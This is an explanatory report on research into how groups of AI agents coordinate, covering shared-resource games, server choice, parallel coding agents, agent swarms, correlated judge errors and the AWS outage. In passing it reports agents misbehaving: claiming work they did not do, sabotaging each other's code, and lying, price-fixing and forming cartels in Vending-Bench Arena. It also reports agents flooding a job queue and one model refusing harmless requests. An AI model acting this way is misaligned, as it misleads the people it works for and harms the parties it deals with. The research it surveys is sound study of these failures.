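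Despite this margin, all five agents survived all 12 rounds in only 52.5% of the 40 runs where they could not make their own binding rules. In 72.5% of these runs, the lake lasted and at least one agent was still fishing at the end.

Rehm also let the lake's capacity shrink during the run. When it fell to 65 tons, the whole group survived in 5% of runs, although careful saving in the early rounds would have kept everyone alive. When it fell to 56 tons, the whole group never survived, but no pattern of fishing could have fed all five, so that result is little evidence of greed.

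Agents that can't talk may do worse still. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim without communication, using the open model Qwen3.5-35B. The fishery lasted 46.5% of the 12 months on average, and the average across all three settings was 26.5%.

The researchers then asked each agent to first work out whether anything it took would be lost to the others and, if so, how to divide the resource. The averages rose to 99% in the fishery and 85% overall. The model could therefore restrain itself, but it needed a prompt that pointed towards the problem.

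Yuan and colleagues also argue that trying to predict other agents backfires, because an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. Their results only partly support this. One of the three prediction methods they tried made the resource run out sooner than it did with plain agents, but the other two made it last longer on average.

### Four households and one reserve

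*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) examines when overuse begins. Four agents each manage the electricity of one household. Each household produces 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) more than it uses during the day and needs 10 kWh at night. Even if every agent saves its household's surplus, the four households together need another 11 kWh a night from a shared reserve.

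The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and partly refills itself each day. If it contains S, the refill is

r × S × (1 − S/60)

where r sets the speed. The refill is largest when the reserve is half full, at 30 kWh, and is zero when the reserve is empty. The researchers started every run at 30 kWh and changed only r, which determined whether the largest possible refill could cover the households' needs.

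| Condition | Largest refill per day | Need per night | Average shortfall below the half-full level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 13.75 kWh | 11 kWh | 0% |
| Threshold | 11 kWh | 11 kWh | 0% to 0.5% |
| Scarcity | 10 kWh | 11 kWh | 13% to 36% |
| Higher scarcity | 9.17 kWh | 11 kWh | 39% to 58% |

The ranges cover three models, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, with ten runs of 24 rounds each. Each group consisted of four copies of one model that could not communicate. The agents preserved the reserve when they could do so without giving anything up, but under higher scarcity they nearly emptied it in 29 of 30 runs.

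The researchers told each agent to keep its household supplied throughout the run and warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity. The agents met their early needs by using up what they would need later. Under higher scarcity, 93% to 99% of the electricity that the grid had to supply in place of the reserve was needed in the second half of the run. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore call the overuse self-defeating.

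The agents could have avoided draining the reserve by using slightly less electricity each night. Under higher scarcity, the households together needed 1.83 kWh more than the reserve could replace, so each had to give up less than 0.5 kWh of its nightly 10 kWh. The best common strategy the researchers calculated for the group kept the reserve at least half full in every condition. Even purely selfish households would have preserved the reserve if they valued each round's electricity at 95% of the previous round's. At 90%, they would have drained it about as far as the agents did. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain the result, and patience supports restraint here as it supports high prices among rival sellers. The researchers add that poor planning or a weak grasp of how the reserve refills could produce the same pattern.

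"Self-defeating" overstates the damage within the 24 rounds, though. Switching off 1.83 kWh a night adds up to about 44 kWh over a run, which the researchers count as equivalent to about 22 kWh from the grid. Depending on the model, the agents took 17 to 40 kWh from the grid on average, so draining the reserve was not clearly worse than saving it over such a short run. The larger loss would come afterwards, because an empty reserve does not refill unless the households restock it themselves. The agents had reason to care about this because they did not know when the run would end.

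Higher reasoning effort cut Gemini's average shortfall under higher scarcity from 46% to 10%, but did not significantly change GPT's or Grok's. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite are small, cheap models, and stronger ones might plan further ahead.

### A hundred agents and sixty places

When capacity is fixed, nobody can destroy it, and the difficulty is deciding who uses it. Suppose 100 agents each want one of 60 places on a server every hour and choose without consulting each other. If each asks for a place with a probability of 60%, the average number of requests is 60, and the typical deviation from that average is

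√(100 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 4.9

If all 100 make the same choice instead, the number of requests is either 0 or 100.

| How the agents choose | Average requests | Typical range | Hours with more than 60 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, 60% chance each | 60 | 55 to 65 | 46% |
| Independently, 50% chance each | 50 | 45 to 55 | 2% |
| All alike, 60% chance | 60 | 0 or 100 | 60% |

Independent agents can nearly eliminate overload by requesting a little less often, which leaves about ten of the server's places empty. If the agents all make the same choice, requesting less often leaves the server completely empty more of the time, and 40 of them are still turned away whenever they do request.

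Economists call this the El Farol problem. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) traces the name to a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico, that people enjoy unless it is crowded. No forecast of the crowd can be right if everyone believes it. For example, if everyone expects the bar to be empty, they will all go.

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had language-model agents play this game in groups of three or four. With four agents and two places, groups of larger models, such as GPT-4-turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds. Groups of smaller models did so in 53.8%, and agents choosing by coin flip would do so in 31.25%.

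The comparison with coin flips is more convincing than the one between large and small models. The researchers also gave the agents personalities, which had a bigger effect than model size. With three agents and one place, overload ranged from 25% when all were cautious to 89% when all were optimists. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the mix of personalities and the way they added randomness may have differed between the runs with large and small models, and *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) raises the same objection.

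Another failure was that about a quarter of the agents rarely asked for a place. Their longest stretch without one averaged 73.5 rounds. An operator that watched only for overload would miss a device that had in effect gone offline.

### Does more sophistication help?

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, argues that whether agents overload a shared resource depends on one number, the ratio of places to agents. Seven agents competed for between one and six places. Below a ratio of about one half, the simplest agents caused the least overload. Above that ratio, a mix of models that learned from experience did best and almost never overloaded the resource. Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should give the cars identical cheap software, while one with five stations should invest in varied models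 that learn.

The experiment is too unusual to support such general advice. Its language models were small versions of GPT-2, Pythia and OPT, with 124 to 410 million parameters, and cannot reason about the game. They only predicted the next number in a list of past attendance figures. Separate code, which knew the capacity, turned each prediction into a probability of asking for a place. Johnson replies that small devices without an internet connection would run models of this size, but that limits the result to those devices.

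The simplest agents also had an advantage. They chose by coin flips that Johnson weighted to the exact ratio of places to agents, which the other agents weren't given. The experiment therefore shows that random choice with the right odds beats these learning agents when places are scarce. It doesn't show the broader claim that intelligence makes things worse.

When places were plentiful, some of the sophisticated agents did worse than overload alone suggested. In the version where agents formed groups, only three or four of the seven typically asked for a place, even when five or six were free, so they avoided overload partly by leaving places empty.

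*Crowded at the Frontier* uses larger groups to test whether a better model keeps its advantage once many competitors use it. In its game, agents win by choosing the less popular of two options. The frontier model's advantage over a weaker model shrank as more agents used the frontier model, and the evidence is consistent with identical agents making the same choices.

### Capacity that nobody uses

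These games penalize crowding, but agents can also crowd one resource while leaving another idle. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each of 16 agents one job to run on either of two servers. Server A could complete six jobs per round, and server B could complete two.

When GPT-6-Luna agents could see how many requests each server had received, all 16 agents in a group chose server A in the first round. The ten that A rejected all switched to server B, which was idle, and the eight that B then rejected all went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups. The groups finished their jobs sooner when they could not see the request counts.

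In the main experiment, server A failed and then recovered, but the status report was two rounds out of date and still listed it as down. Agents often never discovered that it had recovered. In one test with GPT-6-Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, agents favoured A in none of 1,152 decisions until the researchers explained that a failed server could come back. In full runs with GPT-6-Luna, this 69-word explanation cut missed deadlines from 61% to 7%.

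Knowing about the recovery was not enough for the agents to use both servers well. The researchers set up a final round with nine jobs left and gave every agent the same correct record, which showed that A had just completed a request. The best division completes eight jobs, six on A and two on B. If all nine agents choose A, they complete six jobs and leave B unused. Agents that choose independently can complete 7.40 jobs on average if each picks A with 74% probability.

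Four of the five models (GPT-6-Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5) sent nearly every request to A and completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite split its requests but sent most to the smaller server, and completed 4.88 jobs. This result does not depend on using weak models, since Sol and Opus are recent and had room to reason.

Selfishness does not explain the waste either. With eight others at A, an agent had a two in three chance of success there and would have been certain to succeed at B, so an agent that cared only about its own job should have switched. The agents did not know that nine jobs were left, but when the researchers told GPT-6-Luna and Haiku this, Haiku still always chose A and GPT-6-Luna did not spread its requests any better on average.

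Giving the agents something to tell them apart helped. Adding a random number to each agent's instructions, without saying what it was for, raised completed jobs from 6.00 to 7.38 with Sol and from 4.88 to 7.42 with Gemini. In a further test, groups of nine agents completed 7.25 jobs with both models when each agent had a different number, but 5.12 with Sol and 5.50 with Gemini when all nine had the same number. Haiku ignored the numbers, GPT-6-Luna almost entirely ignored them, and Opus refused a third of the requests that contained one.

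Crowding is harmless if the popular server can finish the work in time. With n jobs left, h rounds to go, and servers that complete a and b jobs per round, the loss when everyone chooses the first server is

min(n, h(a + b)) − min(n, ha)

For the nine jobs above, the loss is 8 − 6 = 2. With one more round, or with only six jobs, the loss is zero, and GPT-6-Luna and Haiku lost nothing in trials of both changes. The shared record did not cause the waste, since every model also fell short of 7.40 without it, and Sol completed only 2.12 jobs.

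### A flooded job queue

Anthropic saw a more extreme failure when it asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117.

This resembles the prisoner's dilemma over the shared quota more than the choice between two servers. An agent that rarely asks for a slot will hardly ever get one when others ask constantly, so each agent has a reason to ask more often, and the requests themselves use up bandwidth. The figures show a flood of useless requests but not how much capacity was lost, because Anthropic does not report how many jobs the system could have accepted. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules for sharing, but says its success would depend on the agents'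 instructions and on how readily the model cooperates.

### When thinking alike is an advantage

Copies of a model tend to make the same choices, which helps when they need to agree but causes problems when they need to spread out. Yuan and colleagues tested both cases by giving pairs of agents ten steps to clear eight targets without communicating. Plain Qwen agents succeeded in 96.7% of episodes when each target required both agents at once, but in only 40.7% when each target required exactly one agent.

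Agents can also divide work if they agree on who does what. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) simulated teams of two to six robots that each had to reach a different goal on a map. The robots ranked the goals and exchanged their rankings once. Whenever several wanted the same goal, each asked its own copy of a language model which robot should have it. The prompt stated that the other robots were using identical models.

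In one example, robot 1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, while robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. Both want G. The team needs 8 steps to finish if robot 1 takes it, because robot 2 then has to walk to H, but only 5 if robot 2 takes it. Both copies named robot 2 to take G, and robot 1 went to H without any discussion.

Across 8,511 such conflicts, robots running five of the seven models agreed at the first attempt more than 90% of the time, and those running Gemma 4 12B did so 99% of the time. Robots running the two Llama models agreed only 60.6% and 70.7% of the time. Most conflicts involved two robots, which would agree half the time if each named one at random, so the weaker Llama model was not far above chance. With every model, teams finished sooner on average than under a fixed rule that gave the goal to the robot with the lowest number.

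All seven were small open models, so this kind of coordination doesn't require a powerful model. The nine agents choosing between servers had a harder task because they received identical instructions and couldn't tell which of them should go to server B. Sinishaw's robots had numbers, positions and a shared table of distances, so the same reasoning could lead them to different goals.

They also shared the objective of finishing quickly as a team. If the robots had different owners, each owner would prefer a robot that claimed the nearest goal for itself, and two robots that reasoned the same way would both claim it.

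## Can agents design, build and run one system together?

Sinishaw's robots could divide their goals without discussion because each had the same table of distances. Agents that build a program together usually know much less about each other's work. Suppose one agent writes a function that returns a customer's orders as a list, while another writes an invoice page that needs a dictionary keyed by order number. The second agent tests its page on a dictionary it made up, so both agents' tests pass, and the page fails only when it receives the real list. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that work for different developers on the same code, includes a mismatch between a list and a dictionary among its examples.

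### Conflicts of text and conflicts of meaning

Programmers usually combine parallel work with Git, a program that compares two sets of changes with the version they both started from. If both changed the same lines, or one edited a file that the other deleted, Git reports a textual conflict. It doesn't run the code, so it would merge the list and the dictionary without a warning.

*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) distinguishes two further kinds of conflict. In a build conflict, the merged code does not compile, for example because one agent added a required input to a function that the other still calls without it. In a semantic conflict, the merged program runs but does the wrong thing.

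*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example of the last kind. One agent speeds up a price service by keeping copies of recently read prices, and changes the update function to delete a copy when its price changes. Another agent adds a function that updates many prices at once, directly in the database. A customer looks up an item that costs 100, a bulk update lowers the price to 80, and the next customer still sees 100. Each change is correct alone, but the first requires every price update to delete the old copy, and the second agent has no way of knowing this.

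Textual conflicts are the easiest to count. Xu and colleagues examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) that coding agents submitted on GitHub. About 79% were open at the same time as another agent-written pull request in the same project. The researchers tried to merge 716 pairs of these overlapping pull requests. Textual conflicts occurred in 19.8% of pairs where both came from the same product, such as OpenAI's Codex, and in 41.7% of pairs from different products.

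The gap does not establish that different products work badly together. A follow-up by the same three researchers, *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026), compared the two kinds of pair within the same 60 projects and found rates of 28% and 43%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The follow-up also found that in 47% of the conflicts, the two pull requests had edited no files in common. The agents had started from different versions of the project, so the merge also had to reconcile changes that other people had made between those versions. So giving each agent its own files doesn't prevent even textual conflicts unless the agents also start from the same version.

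### When one agent does better than two

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026), the best-known test of whether coding agents can work as a pair, has 652 tasks built from 12 open-source libraries. Each task is to add two features that affect overlapping code but can coexist, which the researchers confirmed by writing a solution that includes both. Each agent gets one feature and its own copy of the code, and the two can message each other at any time. The researchers then merge the agents' work and run the tests for both features.

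Pairs of agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent implementing both features. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. Some of that decline may be because larger groups have more features to get right.

Messages between agents reduced textual conflicts but did not significantly increase success. Khatua and colleagues' explanation is that agents can agree on where to edit without agreeing on what to build. In one case, two agents divided up the lines of a file but never discussed which parameter values their code should use, and the merged program failed.

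The researchers read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, an agent had been told its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. One said it had added a check at particular lines, but the merged code did not contain it. In the remaining 26%, communication broke down, such as when an agent never answered a direct question about which approach to take. Because each agent worked on a separate copy, neither could verify what the other said it had done.

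Dividing the work does not have to cause this many failures. In the October 2026 version of the study, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved 9 out of 10 tasks under the same constraints, compared with 3 out of 10 for agents. Pairs of agents built on the best models failed about half the time even when each agent could implement its own feature alone.

However, *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excluded 183 of the benchmark's 652 tasks as broken. If the original pairs failed all of those, excluding them would raise the pairs' success rate from 25% to about 35%. The single agent faced the same broken tasks, so its advantage is probably real.

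Scores have also risen. On the 469 remaining tasks, the best previously released pair without a leader solved 59%, and the best team with a lead agent solved 74%. Relic, a system in which agents turn recurring problems into rules that software enforces, solved 79%. These systems don't all use the same model, so it is hard to tell from these scores which design is best.

A comparison on 47 tasks is more useful because every agent in it used Claude Opus 4.6. Even with this newer model, an ordinary pair solved only 13 tasks, while a single agent solved 26. Organising the pair with Relic removed this loss. The Relic pair solved 28 tasks, but its two-task lead is too small to show that two agents did better than one.

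### Separate requests from separate people

CooperBench agents know they are teammates, but in a large company, two developers may each send an agent to change the same code without knowing about each other. Mediratta and colleagues created the benchmark ParallACT, released in November 2026, to test this situation.

It contains two kinds of task. In complementary tasks, the agents' parts have to fit together, as with the list and the dictionary. In contradictory tasks, both requests change the same code, and the obvious implementations conflict. For example, one agent might be asked to add an option for choosing which fields a function returns, and the other to add an option for compact output, and both might put their option in the same position. A programmer who saw both requests would give each option its own position.

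The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks. The researchers tried three ways of merging parallel work, including a model that resolves conflicts, and counted a success if any of the three produced working code.

| How the agents worked | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
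| Two at once, each told that the other exists | 26% | 60% |
| Two at once, free to send messages through a shared file | 20% | 63% |
| Two at once, told to announce and reconcile each change in the file | 22% | 71% |
| The same, with a private inbox for each agent | 32% | 77% |
| Two at once, with messages and each other's requests | 56% | 83% |
| One after the other | 54% | 77% |

The fall from 62% to 16% partly results from how the researchers chose the tasks. They kept a contradictory task only if correct solutions to the two requests failed when combined, so agents unaware of each other could succeed only if their solutions happened to be compatible. Letting these agents check their work against the tests for their own request raised success only to 38%.

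More surprisingly, communication helped little. The gain from knowing about the other agent could be due to chance. On contradictory tasks, only the version with private inboxes did significantly better than no contact, and it used more than twice as many tokens, weighted by price, as a single agent. Six combinations of open-weight models and coding tools had similar difficulties. With no contact, their average success fell from 60% to 19% on contradictory tasks and from 72% to 53% on complementary ones.

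In 88% of the conversations about contradictory tasks, the agents discussed the code where their requests clashed, and in 59% they agreed on specific names, inputs or who would edit what. But they left about a third of their messages unread, and they read fewer than a quarter before starting to edit, because they mainly checked for messages at the beginning and end of their work. Late reading can't explain the failures in CooperBench, where each message appeared automatically in the recipient's next prompt.

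Some pairs of agents agreed on a correct design but still failed. In some cases, they used different variable names or quotation marks, which was enough to cause a textual conflict. In others, each agent left the merging to the other.

Agents did much better when they knew both requests. With that knowledge, they put one agent in charge of the disputed code in 85% of the conversations about contradictory tasks, and those runs succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. Sometimes one agent did all the work and the other withdrew, which defeats the purpose of having two. Success was also fairly high, at 58% and 77%, when one agent received both requests and passed each to a separate subagent. So the main obstacle seems to be that no agent knows both requests, and the number of agents seems to matter less.

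Agents that worked one after the other recovered most of the loss and used about as many tokens as agents working at the same time. But each agent has to wait for the one before it, which is impractical with a hundred agents. The second agent also overwrote much of the first one's work in 23% of hand-offs on contradictory tasks. Showing agents the history of earlier edits raised the overall rate of overwriting from 15% to 30%, because they often mistook the other agent's changes for failed attempts at their own task.

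### How often do changes pass alone and fail together?

ParallACT measures how well agents handle clashes that researchers built in, not how often clashes arise in ordinary work. Xia and colleagues looked for natural clashes in Django, a widely used framework for building websites. They took 417 pairs of related changes already accepted into Django and had agents redo the two changes in each pair separately. They counted a failure only if a test passed with each agent's change alone but failed with the two combined.

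This happened in 1 of 834 runs. The researchers' first count was higher because they ran only one task's tests on each separate change but both tasks' tests on the combined code. As a result, some changes that were already faulty on their own were counted as coordination failures.

The researchers then deliberately created clashes. A script renamed one of 12 real Django functions, gave it an extra required input or changed the type of its result. Meanwhile, an agent built on GPT-5.5 wrote code that had to use the old version. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs (97%), although Git had merged it without a conflict. When the agent received a short message describing the change, 82% of the runs succeeded.

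The rate in everyday work could be almost anywhere between these extremes. The agents in the second experiment had to rely on a function whose change they could not see, so failure was nearly guaranteed. The first experiment made failure less likely, because human developers and reviewers had probably already made the accepted changes compatible, and the researchers had discarded every pair whose original versions conflicted textually. A realistic estimate would require records of what parallel agents write before anyone reviews it. The 82% is also optimistic, because the message was complete and described a finished change, while real agents often have to explain work still in progress.

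### Swarms of 10 to 80 agents

Anthropic tested much larger groups by asking swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they all shared a forum and a code repository. Each swarm worked for 12 hours.

Anthropic measured what share of the agents' pull requests was merged into the main version of the game, and how much the agents worked on the same files. The second measure, code sharing, is the proportion of the code in an agent's files that other agents wrote, weighted toward the files the agent contributed to most. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 50% of another would score about 0.24. An agent that works only on its own files scores 0.

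| Models | Pull requests merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Few, and fewer as the swarm grew | Agents edited the same files |
| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Most | Very little |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 swarm opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 swarm opened 980, but both finished few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided this problem by mostly keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents regularly worked on each other's files and still merged most of their changes.

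Anthropic describes the Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents as hardly working together. That may be too harsh, because human teams also assign files to owners to avoid conflicts. Whether dividing the files this way is a weakness depends on how well they fit together, which neither measure captures. Even a merged pull request can contain changes that don't work with the rest of the code. The games don't settle the question, because all the swarms produced bad games, with confusing interfaces and a pace unsuited to human players. Sonnet 5's result is evidence that agents can share files without abandoning much of their work, but not that they built a better game.

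Telling the agents which teams to form, or appointing one of them chief executive, made little difference. These agents had a common goal, but when Anthropic gave other agents incompatible instructions for the same system, they sabotaged each other's work.

### Do more agents build better programs?

A developer who controls all the agents can put one of them in charge, but the benefit may not be worth the cost. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026, *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*) asked agents to build whole programs, either alone or with up to 20 subagents to delegate parts to. On randomly chosen tasks, the subagents raised the share of tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points and made the work 2.6 to 3.8 times as expensive.

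The gains were larger on hard tasks, partly because agents working alone stopped too early, which newer models do less. On one task, rebuilding a database tool, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the tests alone and 77% with subagents. It passed 75% alone when the researchers told it to study the original tool's behaviour thoroughly before writing any code. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone, and subagents added only 2 percentage points.

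Very large groups can still make progress on the hardest programs. In *Agensh* (2026), agents chose their own subtasks, shared a workspace and exchanged messages, with no orchestrator (an agent or program that divides up the work). On five difficult programs, going from 1 agent to 128 raised the average share of tests passed from 19% to 29%. Every group had the same six hours, but larger groups had more agents running, so the comparison is mainly useful to someone short of time rather than money.

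### Physical engineering

Agents that design a physical object can also make mismatched assumptions. If an aerodynamics agent gave the load on a drone's wing in newtons and a structural agent read the number as pounds, the structural agent would design the wing for more than four times the real load and make it far too heavy. Both agents' simulations would still run without an error.

Published systems mostly put one agent in charge. In *Engineering.ai* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a "Chief Engineer" agent plans the design of a drone wing, assigns work to specialists in aerodynamics, structures, noise and optimisation, and tells them which files to exchange. For example, the structural agent reads the loads that the aerodynamics agent has calculated. *Engineering.ai* reports a 100% success rate across more than 400 configurations, where success means that the simulations ran without technical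 failures or human help. The researchers did not measure how often the specialists' assumptions disagreed.

*EngiAgent* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) used a similar arrangement for 53 engineering problems, such as scheduling and control. A coordinator sends work back and forth between five agents that analyse a problem, model it, check the model, solve it and evaluate the result. Depending on the language model, 51% to 75% of the solutions met all the physical, safety and operating constraints. The coordinator improved this rate by more than 10% on average compared with a fixed sequence of agents. This supports sending errors back to the right specialist, but it does not measure how often specialists conflict.

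A team of agents can produce a bad design without a coordination failure, because agents working alone also make design errors. In *PhysDesignBench* (2026), which tests individual pairings of a model and an agent program on engineering design, a reviewing model found incompatible physical assumptions in 33% of the work by the open-weight model GLM 5.3 Flash. To find out what teamwork adds to such errors, researchers would need to give the same design task to a single agent and to a team, as Khatua and colleagues did for code.

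### The AWS outage of October 2025

Coordination can also fail while a system is running, even in ordinary software. On 19 and 20 October 2025, an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, disrupted services for more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains the cause. The components were not AI agents, and they all had the same owner and compatible goals, so this was miscoordination.

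The trouble began with DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find it through the domain name system (DNS), which translates a name into the numerical addresses of servers. One component, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan of which servers should receive traffic. Three others, called Enactors, put the plans into effect. They work independently so that the system keeps running if one of them fails. The outage developed in five steps:

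1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began to apply it, but unusual delays slowed it down.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The second Enactor then started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At the same moment, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check had been correct at the start but was now out of date.
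5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use. This left the address without any servers and also prevented every Enactor from applying another plan.

Each rule makes sense on its own, as the two changes to the price service did. Running several Enactors protects against breakdowns, the check is meant to keep old plans out, and the clean-up removes plans that nobody should need. The first Enactor would have avoided the failure if it had checked again immediately before replacing the plan. Opus 4.8 tends to start editing before it reads its messages, which creates a similar risk because an agent can act on information that has gone out of date since it began.

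Engineers restored the DNS information by hand in about two and a half hours, but other automated systems had fallen behind by then. The system that manages AWS's physical servers must regularly renew a lease on each one before it can start new virtual servers there. Many leases had expired during the outage. When the system tried to renew them all, the attempts took so long that they timed out and had to be queued again. Like the agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue, the system generated so much work that it couldn't make progress. Engineers had to limit new requests and restart parts of the system.

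A third failure followed when new virtual servers went into service before their network settings had arrived. Automatic health checks alternately failed and passed, even where the equipment was sound, and another automatic process then took working capacity out of service. Engineers stopped this by switching that process off. AWS also disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the timing fault and add protection against wrong plans.

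## Why do agents that behave well alone do badly together?

Each component in the AWS outage followed a sensible rule, and the failure came from how the rules combined. Groups of AI agents can fail like this when they all make the same mistake, believe the wrong source, receive contradictory instructions, or react to a signal that their own reactions then change.

### Five votes that may count as one

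Suppose five agents vote on whether a piece of code is safe, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 94%

If five agents are copies that always make the same errors, and each is right 80% of the time, their majority vote is also right only 80% of the time. The four extra agents add only false confidence, because a unanimous vote looks more reliable than one opinion.

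Real models fall between these extremes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. A standard formula converts the overlap between the models' errors into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With φ at 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and five are equivalent to about 2. An unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

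The panel was right on 72% of the questions, about the same as its best member. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached 94%. Some of the shared errors may be defensible, because a third of the questions were the ones people disagreed on most. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%.

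Mixing models from different companies helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

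Copies of one model can make very similar choices. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building test, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate lines of work the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When the company asked each agent in another group to make something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned each other.

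Similar choices did more harm in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agents could talk to each other, but they all settled on the same strategy and stopped cooperating at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run on the same model.

### Whom to believe

Agents that rely on each other's reports also have to decide which reports to trust. Anthropic tested this by having an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not observe. Four scripted scouts sent it partly overlapping reports, and one scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable, but it could identify the liar by checking whose reports contradicted those of two others. When the scout's rate of lying was higher, Claude Mythos 5 still chose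 the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

Another experiment tested the opposite error, in which a group overlooks a fact that only one member holds. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives the example of four agents that must choose where to send people in an emergency. All four know that West City and East Town have good shelter, and that a mudslide has blocked the footpaths to North Hill. Only one agent knows that the river's water level is just below the bridge to West City, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together, these facts rule out West City. The other two agents hold facts that together rule out the tunnel to East Town, so the group should choose North Hill, which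 people can still reach by its driveway.

Across 65 such tasks and 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts. In Anthropic's version, groups of four chose between two options. Mythos 5 groups were right about 85% of the time, but groups built on other Claude models were right only 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

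Anthropic points out that making the agents more suspicious, or less, would solve one problem and worsen the other. An agent that distrusts any lone report will ignore both the lying scout and the colleague who knows about the dam, while an agent that takes every lone report seriously will listen to both.

An agent could try to tell the two cases apart by checking what each report contradicts. The liar's reports contradict other scouts' observations, while the news about the dam contradicts only the conclusion the group was heading towards. Reputation can also help, because it lets a listener trust some sources more than others.

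Distrust explains only part of the hidden-fact failures, because agents often never mention the fact. When Li and colleagues made every agent reveal everything it knew in its first message, the success rate on 18 tasks rose from 4% to 93% with GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 98% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents could reason from the facts once they had them, but they did not realise that others might know something different.

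Telling one of four agents to argue against the rest raised accuracy from 23% to 49% with GPT-4.1 but cut it from 89% to 31% with Gemini. The size of the effect is uncertain because the test used only a few tasks and Gemini's score without a dissenter varied greatly between sets of tasks.

Training agents to resist manipulation can have side effects. Anderson reports that Anthropic traced some of Claude's lying and price-fixing in Vending-Bench Arena to business training and to training against hostile agents, and that the behaviour disappeared when the company left this training out of Opus 4.8. However, Andon Labs still found that model forming some cartels.

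### Three agents rewrite one program

Agents can also fail because their principals have asked for incompatible things. Anthropic built a test of this based on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of one Claude model each had their own virtual machine and access to a fourth, which ran a service's Python backend (the part that users don't see). One copy had instructions to rewrite the backend in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. None of them knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model, for four hours each time.

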